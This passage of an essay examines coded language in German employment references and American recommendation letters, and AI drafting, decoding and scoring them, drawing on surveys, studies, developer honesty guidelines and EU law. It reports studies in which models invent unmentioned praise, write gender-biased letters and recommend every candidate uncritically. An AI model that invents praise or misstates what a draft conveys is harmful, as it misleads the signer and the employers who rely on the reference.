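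The writer's knowledge matters most in the last case. A manager in Stuttgart signs an accurate German reference with the phrase "to our full satisfaction", knowing that the employee is moving to Ohio. She foresees that somebody there will misread it, but she doesn't intend that. Carson draws the same distinction with a frightened witness who testifies falsely to save his life and misleads the court only as a side effect. By Carson's definition, deception must be intentional, so the manager deceives nobody.

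The manager's position changes if she writes to Ohio herself, in English. The servant who said that Madam was not at home spoke in code only if he believed that the visitor would understand it. The manager knows that her reader won't understand hers, so she can't be using the phrase to convey a 3, and it has only its ordinary English meaning. If she was content with the man's average work, she has said something true that will give a false impression. If she writes that a deficient worker performed "by and large to our satisfaction" and was never satisfied with him, she has lied. Lewis's account gives the same result, because the convention that made the phrase mean a grade doesn't extend to Ohio, so its meaning in German references doesn't excuse her.

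She could prevent the misunderstanding with one sentence about the German scale, and because that is so easy, it is less convincing to call the reader's mistake a side effect. But she may not know where a reference will end up, though the employee usually does. If Mr D sends a literal translation and counts on an American employer to read it as high praise, he intentionally causes a false belief. On Carson's definition he is deceiving the employer, even though someone else wrote the words and all of them are accurate.

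## When an AI writes the reference or letter

Managers and professors who let software draft their references send out words they didn't choose, as Mr D would if he applied in Ohio. Unlike him, they may not know how an insider will read those words.

### How many writers use AI

*Jedes siebte Unternehmen schreibt Arbeitszeugnisse mit KI* (2026), a press release from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, reports that 14% of German firms use AI to write references and another 52% are interested. In 2024, 45% could imagine doing so. Interviewers phoned 602 firms with at least three employees between late April and June 2026. The 14% is a share of firms, not of references, so a firm that once asked a chatbot to polish a sentence may count the same as one that automates the whole job. Bernhard Rohleder, who runs Bitkom, said many firms hold back because they worry about data protection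 and aren't sure how to apply the EU's AI Act to personnel work.

American teachers took up AI earlier. The research organisation foundry10 surveyed teachers and students in 2024, and Education Week (2024) reported that 130 teachers used AI for recommendation letters and 267 did not. About half of the users wanted to make the task less stressful. About half of the non-users feared that their letters would lack a personal touch, and a little over 40% worried about the ethics of passing off partly AI-written work as their own. In EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025), a co-author of the study said that use had most likely grown since.

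The best figures on letters about future doctors come from detection software. Hawthorne, Tamburini and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications*, ran 660 letters to one programme in Connecticut through a detector. It flagged 5.6% of the letters from the 2022–23 season, 5.0% from 2023–24 and 17.6% from 2024–25. An earlier evaluation had found that this detector mistakes about 5% of human writing for AI writing, so false alarms could explain nearly all the flags in the first two seasons. If the same error rate held in the last season, the true share of AI-written letters was about 13%.

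Even that estimate is shaky, because the detector also flagged 65% of applicants' personal statements for 2022–23, and most of those applicants would have applied before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The software may therefore be much less reliable on polished prose than the evaluation suggested. It could also miss an AI draft that a professor had thoroughly reworked. Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) advised against using detection on individual applications after a similar study, *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*.

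### Accidental messages from text blocks

Employers automated references before they had chatbots. The Swiss magazine Beobachter explains in *So erkennen Sie ein schludriges Arbeitszeugnis*, first published in 2022, that employers now use special software to assemble most references from prewritten sentences.

One such reference went to a controller, someone who monitors a company's finances. Her employer praised her work highly and greatly regretted her departure, but also wrote that she "regularly informed" others about her area of work. She had handled confidential data, and discretion had been her first duty, so she wondered whether her boss was hinting that she talked too much.

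The boss who praised the controller for keeping colleagues informed almost certainly didn't mean it as a complaint. Beobachter describes the sentence as a common stock phrase and thinks the bosses in its examples meant no harm. Whoever composed it had no particular job in mind, and nobody asked whether it suited a controller. But readers assume, as Grice's hearers do, that a writer has a reason for each remark. For most jobs the reason is obvious, because keeping colleagues informed is a virtue. When the job involves guarding secrets, the most likely reason is a complaint.

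Text blocks can also create omissions that look like coded criticism. The head chef of a social institution received a very good reference that mentioned his sound judgement, his "solutions" and his brisk way of working, but neither his food nor the recipes he had created. The magazine remarks that the reference could just as well have described a bookkeeper. A reader trained to notice gaps would suspect that he cooked badly, but more likely the software had no sentence about cooking.

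Other blocks produce false praise. A supermarket employee ordered goods and filled shelves, but her reference said she had a talent for negotiation and closed sales with ease.

An innocent motive wouldn't excuse any of this in a German court. But Beobachter concedes that text blocks ensure a certain quality in large firms, which issue dozens of references a year. If a block's author has matched its wording to the satisfaction scale, a manager who selects a 3 will get text that means a 3.

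A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, has roughly the opposite strengths. It composes new sentences, so it can easily mention menus in a chef's reference and discretion in a controller's. But its praise may not match a particular grade, and it can invent details such as the menus.

### What models write

*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* (Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that suggests what happens to the judgement in a letter when the writer doesn't supply any. For each of seven students whom a family medicine programme in West Virginia had invited for interviews, the researchers collected two real letters and had ChatGPT 3.5 write a third, using qualifications from the student's personal statement. Eight faculty members then rated the quality of each letter from 1 to 5, without knowing that a machine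 had written some of them.

| Letters about | Real letters | ChatGPT letters |
|---|---|---|
| Students the programme had scored lower | 2.85 | 4.17 |
| Students the programme had scored higher | 3.63 | 4.13 |
| All seven | 3.29 | 4.14 |

The faculty preferred the ChatGPT letters, but the difference between the first two rows matters more. Real letters about the stronger students scored 0.78 points higher than those about the weaker ones. The ChatGPT letters scored practically the same for both groups, so a reader could not have used their quality to tell the groups apart.

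The raters judged the letters, not the students, and someone can write an excellent letter about a weak student. The study also covered only seven students and used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date. A newer model would surely write better prose, but it still couldn't know how a student behaved on the ward unless somebody told it, and here the only informant was the student. Snedegar and colleagues raise the possibility that AI inflates the qualifications of weaker candidates.

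Many professors do supply a judgement. *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes two of them. Lisa Daniels Torrisi, who teaches critical care at Emory University, writes bullet points about a student and has Microsoft Copilot turn them into paragraphs. Ronald Rodriguez, a urologist in San Antonio, dictates his impressions in no particular order, gets an organised draft in about 30 seconds, and edits it after several rounds of revision. The older method wasn't entirely personal either. Rodriguez says he used to open an old letter, change the name and add some observations.

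It is unclear whether such drafts are better than human letters. The same article mentions a 2024 study in which three Canadian programme directors preferred 13 human letters to ChatGPT's alternatives, and another in which reviewers of letters for faculty promotions saw no difference in quality. Readers also have trouble telling ChatGPT's letters from human ones, according to a 2023 study by Carl Preiksaitis, an emergency physician at Stanford, and his colleagues, which PsyPost reported in *ChatGPT-created letters of recommendation are nearly indistinguishable from human-authored letters, study finds* (2023). If readers can't tell which praise a machine wrote, they have no way to discount it separately from the writer's own.

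Models can also describe men and women differently in letters. In the best-known early test, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and Alpaca, a smaller model, the same biographies with the names and genders swapped. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca 4,228. Letters for men had more sentences presenting the person as a leader or initiator, and the difference was large for both models. Letters for men were also more positive and more formal, though for each model one of these two differences was statistically weak.

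Wan and colleagues then used another program to pick out the sentences that didn't follow from the biography. These sentences showed the same bias, and in some respects a stronger one. From one biography, ChatGPT invented an "easygoing nature" for the woman and "natural talent" for the man.

That kind of invention could do more damage in a German reference than in an American letter. The nearest German word to "easygoing" is *umgänglich*, which has an ironic ring in references, as the federal judges noted in Mr K's case, so an invented compliment could read as a criticism. This is conjecture, since the 2023 test covered letters in English.

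A more recent test covered German texts, though they were résumés, not references. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 real but anonymous job profiles with 40 names and had each model write all 1,200 résumés. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3, all fairly small. The researchers then removed the names and neutralised gendered words such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman). Simple statistical programs could still reliably identify the résumés that had carried a woman's name, because the models had used slightly different neutral words for men and women. The programs could hardly distinguish résumés written under German names from those written under Turkish ones.

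Letters written by people contain gender cues too. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that models guessed the applicant's gender from real residency letters with up to 68% accuracy, even with names and pronouns removed. "Emotional" and "humanitarian" were typical of letters about women. A model trained on human letters may therefore have picked up gendered wording from them. These studies don't show whether today's strongest models still write this way, or whether any model uses the satisfaction scale correctly.

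### One clerk and four drafts

Suppose a manager asks an AI model for a qualified reference for Ms Vogel, a purchasing clerk who is leaving after four years. He types that her work was *zufriedenstellend* ("satisfactory"). The word for a grade of 3, *befriedigend*, also means "satisfactory", but the phrase on the scale that sounds most like his is "zu unserer Zufriedenheit", which stands for a 4. A model that simply matches his wording may therefore give Ms Vogel a worse grade than he intended.

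The model asks what he meant. He explains that she placed orders correctly and did what the job required, though she sometimes needed reminding about a deadline and rarely did more than he asked. That is a 3 by the school definition the federal judges used. The model could now write any of the following.

| Draft | What an insider would believe | What an outsider would believe | Is it lawful? | Does it deceive? |
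|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to our full satisfaction" | Her work was average | Her work was excellent | Yes | No, unless someone counts on an outsider's mistake |
| "always to our full satisfaction", because the manager asks for a better grade | Her work was good, or average if the reader discounts | Her work was excellent | No, because it is untrue | Yes, readers who trust the grade |
| "Her work was only average. She needed reminders about deadlines and showed little initiative." | Her work was poor, and perhaps there was a quarrel | Her work was average | Probably not, because it is needlessly harsh | Not intentionally, but insiders will think too badly of her |
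| "With her keen eye for detail and warm manner, she was a real asset to colleagues and suppliers. We were satisfied with her work." | Something is wrong, since a weak grade sits among warm words | Her work was excellent | No, because it is unclear and partly invented | Not intentionally, but nobody learns the truth |

The coded 3 is the only draft that is clearly lawful, but readers who discount every grade will read it as a 4. Without changing the grade, the manager can help Ms Vogel by describing the orders she handled and mentioning a true strength that matters in purchasing. He can also thank her warmly if he is grateful, since the courts leave that up to him.

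The manager may want the higher grade to offset that discount, but it would still be untrue. If he says he has reconsidered and she really was better than most clerks, a 2 may be the honest grade, and the model has no reason to hold him to his first remark.

A model with a simple rule to speak plainly would probably write the blunt draft. Every word in it is true, and an American would understand it quite well. A German personnel manager, unused to open criticism, would suspect something worse than a few late orders. The draft probably also breaches the duty of benevolence, because needing an occasional reminder over four years is a minor fault. Swiss law is more tolerant of criticism, but *Beobachter* explains that even there a negative remark must be true and matter for the job as a whole. Plain wording would be safer in an ordinary prose reference that ends with *befriedigend*, if the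 courts accept that.

The fluent draft seems the most likely accident with a general-purpose chatbot, because it reads like a good reference to anyone who doesn't know the scale. "We were satisfied with her work" comes close to the phrase for a 4. The draft praises a keen eye for detail that the manager never mentioned, and its sentence about colleagues and suppliers leaves out superiors. If Ms Vogel noticed all this, she could demand a correction, but she would more likely be pleased with the reference and send it out.

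An American professor writing for a middling student has no equivalent of the coded 3, because no phrase in American letters has such a settled meaning. If she tells a model that the student was "solid", the model may repeat the word, which Berlacher lists as a warning to residency directors, or replace it with "outstanding". It would do better to ask her what the student did and how he compared with others she has taught.

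### What developers ask of their models

Some AI developers publish the standards of honesty they want their models to meet. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the American company Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic also uses the document to train them.

Anthropic wants Claude to be more honest than many people think they need to be. Someone who dislikes a present may say they love it, but Claude "should not even tell white lies of this kind." The company also asks Claude never to create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. Applied to reference writers, these rules would forbid much of what they do, including the salesman's reference that mentions only his one good year.

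But Anthropic applies them only to sincere assertions, in which Claude itself claims that something is true. A persuasive essay that a user has asked for is a performative assertion, which both sides know is not a direct expression of Claude's own views. A reference that a manager will sign seems to be performative too. He knows that the model has never met Ms Vogel, so he won't take "always to our full satisfaction" as the model's opinion of her.

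Whether Claude should help with an untrue reference is then a question about harm. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to write deceptive texts or help people deceive. In less clear cases it asks Claude to weigh, among other things, how likely and severe the harm is, how directly Claude would cause it, and whether the person could easily get the same thing elsewhere. An undeserved 2 for a clerk does limited harm, the phrase is on every list, and the manager decides whether to use it. A glowing reference for a bookkeeper who embezzled money, or for a vice principal whom pupils have accused, could severely harm people who can't protect themselves. By these criteria Claude should refuse to write the glowing references, but it's unclear whether it should write the 2.

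Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same request, because its answer works more like a policy than a single choice. Of 1,000 managers who ask for a 2 after describing work that fits a 3, some will have described the work carelessly and others will want to avoid an argument. If Claude refused all of them, it would be unfair to the employees who deserve a 2. If it always agreed, it would help inflate references on a scale no single generous manager could match. Claude can separate the two groups by asking each manager whether he thinks the work was good, at least when the managers answer honestly.

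The accurate coded phrase is easier to defend. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't deceive anyone by answering within a framework that is clear from the context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. German references are such a framework for a German personnel manager but not for an employer in Ohio, so this defense doesn't apply when it's clear that the reference is going to one.

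Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe honesty as one of the default behaviours set by OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The *Model Spec* also says that when OpenAI customises or localises its own products, the changes should never override any principle that ranks above a "guideline", except where the law requires it. A local custom of generous grades would therefore not be enough to override a higher-ranking principle. German reference law could override one, but it requires the grade to be true, so it would push the model in the same direction as honesty.

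People who hold themselves to strict standards of honesty disagree about when convention excuses saying something untrue. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, allows exceptions for words that everybody knows have lost their meaning, for games in which the players have agreed to lie, and for "certain forms of navigation of bureaucracy and paperwork." A manager might call a reference paperwork, but the next employer, who reads it to decide whom to hire, would also have to agree that its words mean nothing.

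### Who vouches for the words

The manager vouches for the reference, whoever drafted it, because he signs it. Secretaries have drafted references for their bosses, and employees have drafted their own, without anyone thinking that the drafter was the one recommending. On Carson's and Saul's accounts of lying, the model isn't lying when it drafts a reference, because it doesn't guarantee to the next employer that the reference is true.

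This answer is partly right, but it assumes that the manager understands what he is signing. A boss can usually tell whether he agrees with a draft his secretary wrote, but the owner of a small firm who reads "we were satisfied with her work" will agree with it without realising that it is code for a grade of 4. The usual safeguard of having a person review everything doesn't catch this kind of mistake, because the reviewer doesn't know the code. In some firms, there may be no human judgement behind the grade. Bitkom found that 12% of firms already use AI in assessing how well people work.

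So the model's honesty matters most in what it tells the manager. Handing over a draft implies that the text expresses what he told it. If the model has added "a keen eye for detail", or used a phrase for a 4 when he described a 3, that implication is false and the model has misinformed him. It can avoid this by saying which grade the main sentence stands for and pointing out anything it added. It should also explain any gap an insider might notice. If the manager then asks for a better grade, it can tell him that giving a grade he doesn't believe in is unlawful, and offer to strengthen the parts that are true.

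A model given only a name and a job title can do little except invent, so it needs some facts before it writes anything. It should find out how the work compared with what the job normally demands, what the person achieved, and whether they dealt with customers, because an insider will look for customers in the sentence on conduct. It should also find out whether there is an earlier interim reference, which may bind the employer, and who will read the document, so that it can suggest a note about the scale if the reader is abroad. Five or six questions are a lot for someone who turned to AI to save time. A form with boxes would collect the answers faster than a conversation, and text-block software could collect them too.

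People disagree about whether the saved time is a gain. Marc Watkins, who studies AI in higher education at the University of Mississippi, told WYSU (2025) that he is "really against" automating letters of recommendation, because it devalues the relationship between professors and students. Juliana Coraor Fried, a doctor who co-wrote an article on the subject, argues in the AAMC piece that AI gives writers time for the personal parts, which AI can't supply. Both could be right about different professors. A letter will be better if the professor uses the saved hour to remember what the student did, but if the professor pastes in the student's résumé, it will be something like the letters in the West Virginia experiment.

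It's less clear what the letter's reader should be told about the use of AI. Daniels Torrisi advises telling both the students and the institutions that receive the letters. Rodriguez points out that using AI carries some stigma. The AAMC quotes a model sentence that begins "I use AI to assist in writing all my letters of recommendation". The word "all" is useful because without it a reader might infer that this student wasn't worth the effort.

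German references don't customarily disclose that an AI drafted them, and a personnel manager used to looking for hints might well read one into such a sentence. He also needs the disclosure less than the manager signing the reference needs an explanation of the draft. A reference is more reliable if its author dictated an honest grade of 3 to a machine than if he typed an undeserved 2 himself.

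## When an AI reads the reference or letter

People who receive references can use AI too. An employee may upload her reference to find out what her boss thought of her. An American employer may ask for a summary of a German reference he can't read, and an HR department may use AI to score several hundred applications. An AI report that serves one of these users well can mislead another.

### One weak reference in three versions

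The invented reference for Ms Lehmann, a sales representative, says she worked "to our satisfaction" and "made every effort", and its sentence on her conduct leaves out customers. An AI could take this literally and write that her employer was satisfied and that she tried hard. It could decode the reference and write that she earned a grade of 4, sold little and had trouble with customers. Or it could quote the words, explain what they conventionally mean, and add how certain each reading is. It would call the grade nearly certain, the weak selling likely and the trouble with customers a guess.

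The table shows what each user would probably believe afterwards.

| User | After a literal report | After a decoded report | After a report with the words, their meaning and its certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Lehmann | She has a good reference. | She got a 4, and her boss accused her of upsetting customers. | Employers will read a 4, and may or may not wonder about customers. |
| An employer in Ohio | She was a strong worker. | She was a weak worker who upset customers. | She was rated a 4, which is low, since most German references give at least a 2. |
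| A firm scoring applicants | She belongs with the people who earned a 1. | She belongs near the bottom, partly because of a guess. | The same as after a decoded report, if the program turns everything into one number. |

The literal report is accurate word for word but leaves all three with a false belief. If the model knows the scale and the user wants to know how good Ms Lehmann was, the model has created the kind of false impression Anthropic asks Claude to avoid. A user who asks only for a word-for-word translation should get one, with a note about the scale.

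The decoded report gets the grade right but presents a guess with the same confidence. That matters more to the employer in Ohio than to Ms Lehmann, because she knows whether she quarrelled with customers.

An AI can usefully explain to a person how certain each reading is, but a score such as 38 out of 100 doesn't show which points came from the settled scale and which from the omission of customers. The program could score only the overall sentence and turn everything else into questions for the interview, where Ms Lehmann could say how many customers she had won.

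Even the fullest report can't tell her whether her boss knew the scale. She would have to ask him.

### A program that learned the grades

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well a large language model decodes German references. The closest work is an older kind of program built by Haufe-Lexware, a publisher that supplies employers with ready-made reference sentences. *Demystifying the Language of German Reference Letters with NLP* describes the data, about 4,700 sentences that the publisher's editors had graded from 1 to 4. Only about 1,100 were distinct, because each appeared in two genders and two tenses. The program counted words and learned which ones went with which grade.

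According to Haufe-Lexware's *Logistic classification of German reference letters*, the program then gave about 63% of new sentences the same grade as professional HR websites did. Guessing among four equally common grades would get 25% right. The program gave a 1 to a sentence saying that a man "at all times" put his knowledge into practice "purposefully and extremely successfully". Removing "extremely" lowered the grade to 2, also removing "at all times" lowered it to 3, and also removing "purposefully" lowered it to 4. The remaining sentence says that he put his knowledge into practice successfully, which an outsider would take as praise.

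The remaining 37% weren't all the program's fault. The websites are lists, and lists grade most sentences differently, apart from the overall one. Haufe-Lexware admits that a person can't always see why a sentence counts as a 1 and not a 2. The figure also treats a near miss the same as a large error. And since the program had encountered "very" only in excellent references, it might give a 1 to somebody whose work was "very bad". A modern language model is unlikely to make that mistake, but better German wouldn't help it decide between two conflicting lists.

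### Taking praise at its word

Interpreting the satisfaction scale only requires having learned it, and the scale was probably in most models' training data. Faint praise and omissions are harder because the reader has to infer what they mean. Researchers have tested this kind of inference in other settings, mostly in English.

The worst result comes from a side check in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a paper on AI players in games of deception. The paper used a language model to label how politely remarks were phrased, and checked the labels on feedback about people's performances, such as recitals. The model recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only one of the 14 veiled ones. With so few veiled remarks, the true recognition rate for them could be as high as a third.

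The paper attributes the model's poor result to how the collection was labelled. The labellers knew what each speaker really thought, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was veiled criticism when the speaker had privately rated the performance 0 out of 3. The model had only the remark. That seems a fair excuse, but a personnel manager never sees the private rating either and has to rely on the convention.

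Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, compared models with people on 271 implicatures (implied meanings). The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, did as well as people at interpreting "some", which usually conveys "not all", and at drawing the conclusions that newspaper readers reach by connecting two sentences. The models struggled to do better than chance on remarks from real conversations.

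Models also often picked the right answer without seeing the remark or its context, so they may have been judging what was plausible in general. A model that reads references this way could miss a criticism if it treats references as kind by default, or find one that isn't there if it treats them as coded.

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025), an earlier paper, is more encouraging. It reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to human readings of implied meaning, including remarks that conveyed a feeling or a judgement, while smaller models did worse. But its prompts were written for the experiment, and made-up examples tend to be clearer than real writing. References fall somewhere in between, since managers write them for real purposes but mostly in set phrases.

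Letting a model think longer doesn't always help it grasp what a sentence implies. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only how much each model reasoned before answering. Someone who hears "Some boys play" normally concludes that not all of them do. With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models drew this kind of conclusion less often from "some" or "or". GPT-5 drew it from "some" about 21 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. The models tended to consider the ordinary reading first and then reject it because, strictly speaking, "some" doesn't rule out "all". A few models, including DeepSeek-V4, drew the conclusion more often when they reasoned more.

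Models were better at keeping the implied meanings of words on a scale of quality. After long reasoning, they still took "adequate" to imply "not good", and several became better at understanding indirect answers. So a model that reasons at length may well notice that "solid" is weaker praise than "outstanding" in an American letter.

The German "always" could be more of a problem, because it resembles "all". A model might reason that an employer who wrote "to our full satisfaction" hasn't ruled out having always been fully satisfied. This is logically correct but would remove the difference between a grade of 3 and a grade of 2. It is conjecture, since Kou and colleagues didn't test references. A model that remembers the grading scale also wouldn't need to reason about the wording.

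### Finding criticism that nobody intended

A model can also misread a reference by relying on supposed codes it learned in training. Lists of them are easy to find online. *Arbeitszeugnis Geheimcode 200 Formulierungen kostenlos*, by the careers advisers Püttjer and Schnierda, offers 200 phrases with translations for free. A school worksheet on the German platform Tutory (2024) suggests that a woman described as "popular with customers in no time" made too many concessions too quickly, though the phrase may simply mean that customers liked her.

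Some lists also get the settled part wrong. An English glossary entry by the company Hyring calls "always to our full satisfaction" a grade 1 and "to our satisfaction" a grade 3. Both ratings are one grade too high. A model that had learned from this page would decode Ms Lehmann's reference and rate it too highly.

In 2011 the federal judges rejected the code Mr K imagined in his reference, partly because translation lists print phrases without their context. A language model can at least read the whole reference, so it could check a suspicious phrase against the surrounding sentences as the judges did. Whether it does so probably depends on the request, because a user who asks "What are the hidden criticisms in this reference?" has already assumed that there are some.

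Chinese online reviews are a rough analogy. Reviewers sometimes disguise a complaint, for instance by writing words that literally mean "newspaper eat" to say "not tasty". *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on several kinds of code. For one kind, based on words that sound alike, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 39% of the reviews that used it. Of the reviews they flagged as using it, 34% of GPT-5-mini's and 43% of Gemini's didn't. Reviewers hide their meaning on purpose, so their codes may be harder to read than the German scale, which every list of reference phrases includes.

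Even a fairly careful decoder raises many false alarms if hidden criticism is rare. Suppose it wrongly suspects three harmless sentences in every hundred, and a reference contains ten sentences of appraisal. It will then find something wrong in about 26% of harmless references. If five references in a hundred really hide a criticism and the decoder catches all five, it will flag about thirty, and only one flag in six will be right. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent of one another.)

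Companies already sell such decoders to employers. Verlingo's *CertificateParser* analyses a one-page reference in about eleven seconds, grades its sentences and offers "recognition and translation of secret codes". Its product page lists 250,997 analyses and 135,235 anomalies, more than one for every two analyses. Many of these may be real, because missing elements count as well as suspicious phrases, but the page doesn't show how many are.

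Employees have similar tools. The Swiss magazine Beobachter offers a digital check of references and, in May 2026, recommended it as the first step for anyone unhappy with theirs. The next steps are to ask the employer for specific changes and, if that fails, to sue. In Germany, the Chamber of Labour in Saarland, which represents employees, advises them to check their references for codes. It describes the codes more soberly than most lists do, as mostly standard phrases that correspond to a grade.

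An employee may have no case even when a check decodes a phrase correctly. Beobachter describes a Swiss clerk whose employer credited her with "rounded" specialist knowledge and "the necessary" experience, when she wanted "sound" knowledge and "much" experience. She was right that the employer's words were weaker, but she lost because her appraisals had noted several times that she lacked expertise in property matters.

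A false alarm does less harm when an employee checks her own reference than when a hiring firm checks it. If the controller whose employer wrote that she "regularly informed" others had run her reference through a check, it might have flagged that sentence. She could then have asked her boss, who would probably have deleted it. If an employee has to sue, Swiss courts charge nothing unless the dispute is worth more than 30,000 francs, and they value a reference at one month's pay. But if a hiring firm's program flags the same sentence, the firm may reject the controller without her ever knowing why. So a tool for employees can point out anything odd if it also shows how doubtful the suspicion is, but a tool for employers should report only what is well established.

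### Scoring letters by their phrases

Researchers have tested AI more directly on American letters. In *Optimizing the Evaluation of Letters of Recommendation* (2024), Morales-Ramirez, Gutierrez and colleagues gave GPT-4 the scoring sheet that Saudek and colleagues had built from surveys of programme directors. The instructions awarded two points for "outstanding student" and one for "highly recommend", and deducted one each for "satisfactory" and "improved" and two for "struggled".

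GPT-4 scored phrases in 30 letters for residencies in obstetrics and gynaecology, and its scores closely matched those that three people had settled on (agreement of 0.82 out of 1). After the researchers revised the instructions, agreement on the same letters rose to 0.92, though the gain wasn't statistically significant. Even after practice, people took about seven minutes per letter, while GPT-4 took 45 seconds.

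The researchers then checked whether the scores were related to how the doctors later performed. They had GPT-4 score all 88 letters for 15 residents who later had persistent deficiencies and 15 similar residents who didn't. The phrase scores averaged 4.5 for residents with deficiencies and 6.0 for the others. The four residents with more than one deficiency averaged 2.2. Scores on the other two parts of the sheet, which rate how detailed a letter is and how well it describes 14 abilities, did not differ overall. Morales-Ramirez and colleagues conclude that AI can reliably identify the "hidden code" in letters.

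That claims too much. The researchers gave GPT-4 the code in its instructions, so they showed that it can apply a list quickly and consistently. The experiment also provides some evidence that the list itself is informative.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The statistical test compares each member of one group with each member of the other, so with 15 residents in each group its result can't exceed 225. The reported result is 772, so the test must have compared letters instead of residents. Because three letters about one resident aren't independent evidence, the true uncertainty is larger than the calculation suggests. The difference between the groups is modest too. If the scores follow a bell curve, a letter about a sound resident would score higher than one about a resident with deficiencies about 61 times in 100.

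The programme had admitted all 30 people, so the scores might separate applicants better in a sample that included those it had turned down.

Only compassion differed, and the residents with deficiencies scored slightly higher on it. Perhaps writers praise a weak student's kindness when there is little else to praise, as an employer might praise punctuality. But comparing 14 abilities gives a fair chance of finding one difference by accident.

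An AI that counts phrases also repeats the known misreadings automatically. A resident loses a point for having "improved," even if the supervisor was delighted by it. "Recommend without reservation" earns a point, as it would have for the Californian vice principal.

Some programs learn from past decisions instead of a list. The review *The Role of Natural Language Processing in Graduate Medical Education* describes several that used letters and other application texts to predict, with moderate to high accuracy, which candidates would get interviews or places. This shows that software can imitate selection committees, but software that does this well will also copy their misreadings.

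Such programs may also pick up things that committees are supposed to ignore, such as gender. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* reports that removing telltale words such as "emotional", on top of names and pronouns, made models at most 5.5% less accurate at guessing an applicant's gender. A scoring program could therefore still treat men's and women's letters differently.

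The letters may not contain much information to extract, either. *A machine learning approach to graduate admissions* mentions a study at the University of California at Los Angeles in which people scored each letter by hand. The letter scores mattered least of the seven factors in the study's model of admissions.

### What European law requires of hiring software

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. *KI im Recruiting*, a guide from Mittelstand-Digital Zentrum Chemnitz, an advice centre for smaller firms, explains that the Act distinguishes between companies that provide a system and those that use it, and that some systems are exempt from the high-risk class. The exemptions cover narrow tasks, such as sorting files, but not programs that build a profile of a person.

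The provider of a high-risk system must assess its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and state its accuracy in the instructions. A firm that uses the system must assign competent people to supervise it, keep its records and tell applicants that the firm is using it. A firm that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can become subject to the provider's duties.

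Companies don't have to comply yet. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For some other kinds of system the date is 2 August 2028.

The duty to state accuracy may be the most useful one for references, but it leaves open what a provider should measure. In the obstetrics experiment, GPT-4's scores agreed almost perfectly with those of people who used the same list, but only weakly predicted who would do well. A provider could truthfully advertise the first result, though applicants would care more about the second. The letter's writer might also want to know how often the program interpreted the letter as intended.

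The rules for hiring probably don't cover a tool that an employee uses to check her own reference, since the tool doesn't help anyone select her. They may not affect many German firms at first either. Hennrich and Schaller (2025), in *Der Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im HR-Bereich*, report on a survey of personnel departments by the research institute ifo and the staffing company Randstad, in which nearly two thirds of the firms thought AI was of little or rather little use. Firms that used AI in recruiting mostly used it to write job advertisements (70%) or place them (55%).

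### When AI-written praise reaches an AI reader

If writers and readers both use AI, one program will treat praise written by another as evidence about the candidate. Experiments have studied AI as a writer and as a reader of references separately, but the effect of combining the two is conjecture.

In the West Virginia experiment, readers gave ChatGPT's letters about weaker and stronger students practically the same ratings. A phrase counter like the one in the obstetrics study would probably have done no better, because a fluent letter for a weak student is likely to contain "exceptional" and "asset" too. Once writers learned which phrases raise the score, they could ask their own software to include them. In Kartik's terms, writers would bunch at the top of the scale sooner, especially if professors are less uncomfortable with exaggerations that a machine typed.

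An AI that judged candidates generously would make this worse. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) describes an experiment in which nine models acted as personnel managers and judged completed hiring questionnaires. No model marked any candidate "Not Recommended", and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat gave every candidate "Strongly Recommend". The models judged questionnaires, not letters, and different instructions might have made them stricter. But a firm that relied on a model this generous would get hardly any help choosing between candidates.

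The German overall grade might be passed on more reliably. If a manager selects a 3, his software writes "to our full satisfaction", and the next employer's software looks the phrase up and reports a 3. If both programs use the same table, the next employer will understand the grade, whether or not the manager chose it honestly. The written phrase would then do little except satisfy the judges who rejected Mr D's table of grades.

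Omissions would be less reliable signals. Text-block software could leave customers out of a conduct sentence only because the block was written for warehouse workers. A decoder would then report possible trouble with customers, and a personnel manager might reject the applicant over a criticism that nobody intended. Text blocks already produce such gaps and vendors sell decoders, so this may be happening now.

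Applicants could also be marked down because their documents seem to be written by AI. In the ifo survey, more than half of the firms said they took a critical view of applications that were obviously made with AI, though they still examined them. If a program marked down a whole application for sounding machine-written, an applicant could lose out because of a reference that her former boss produced with a chatbot and that, unlike her cover letter, she can't rewrite.

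Concrete facts are the part of a reference most likely to pass through both programs unchanged. If Ms Lehmann had won fourteen new customers and her manager had typed that in, the next employer would probably see that fact and wouldn't need a code to understand it.
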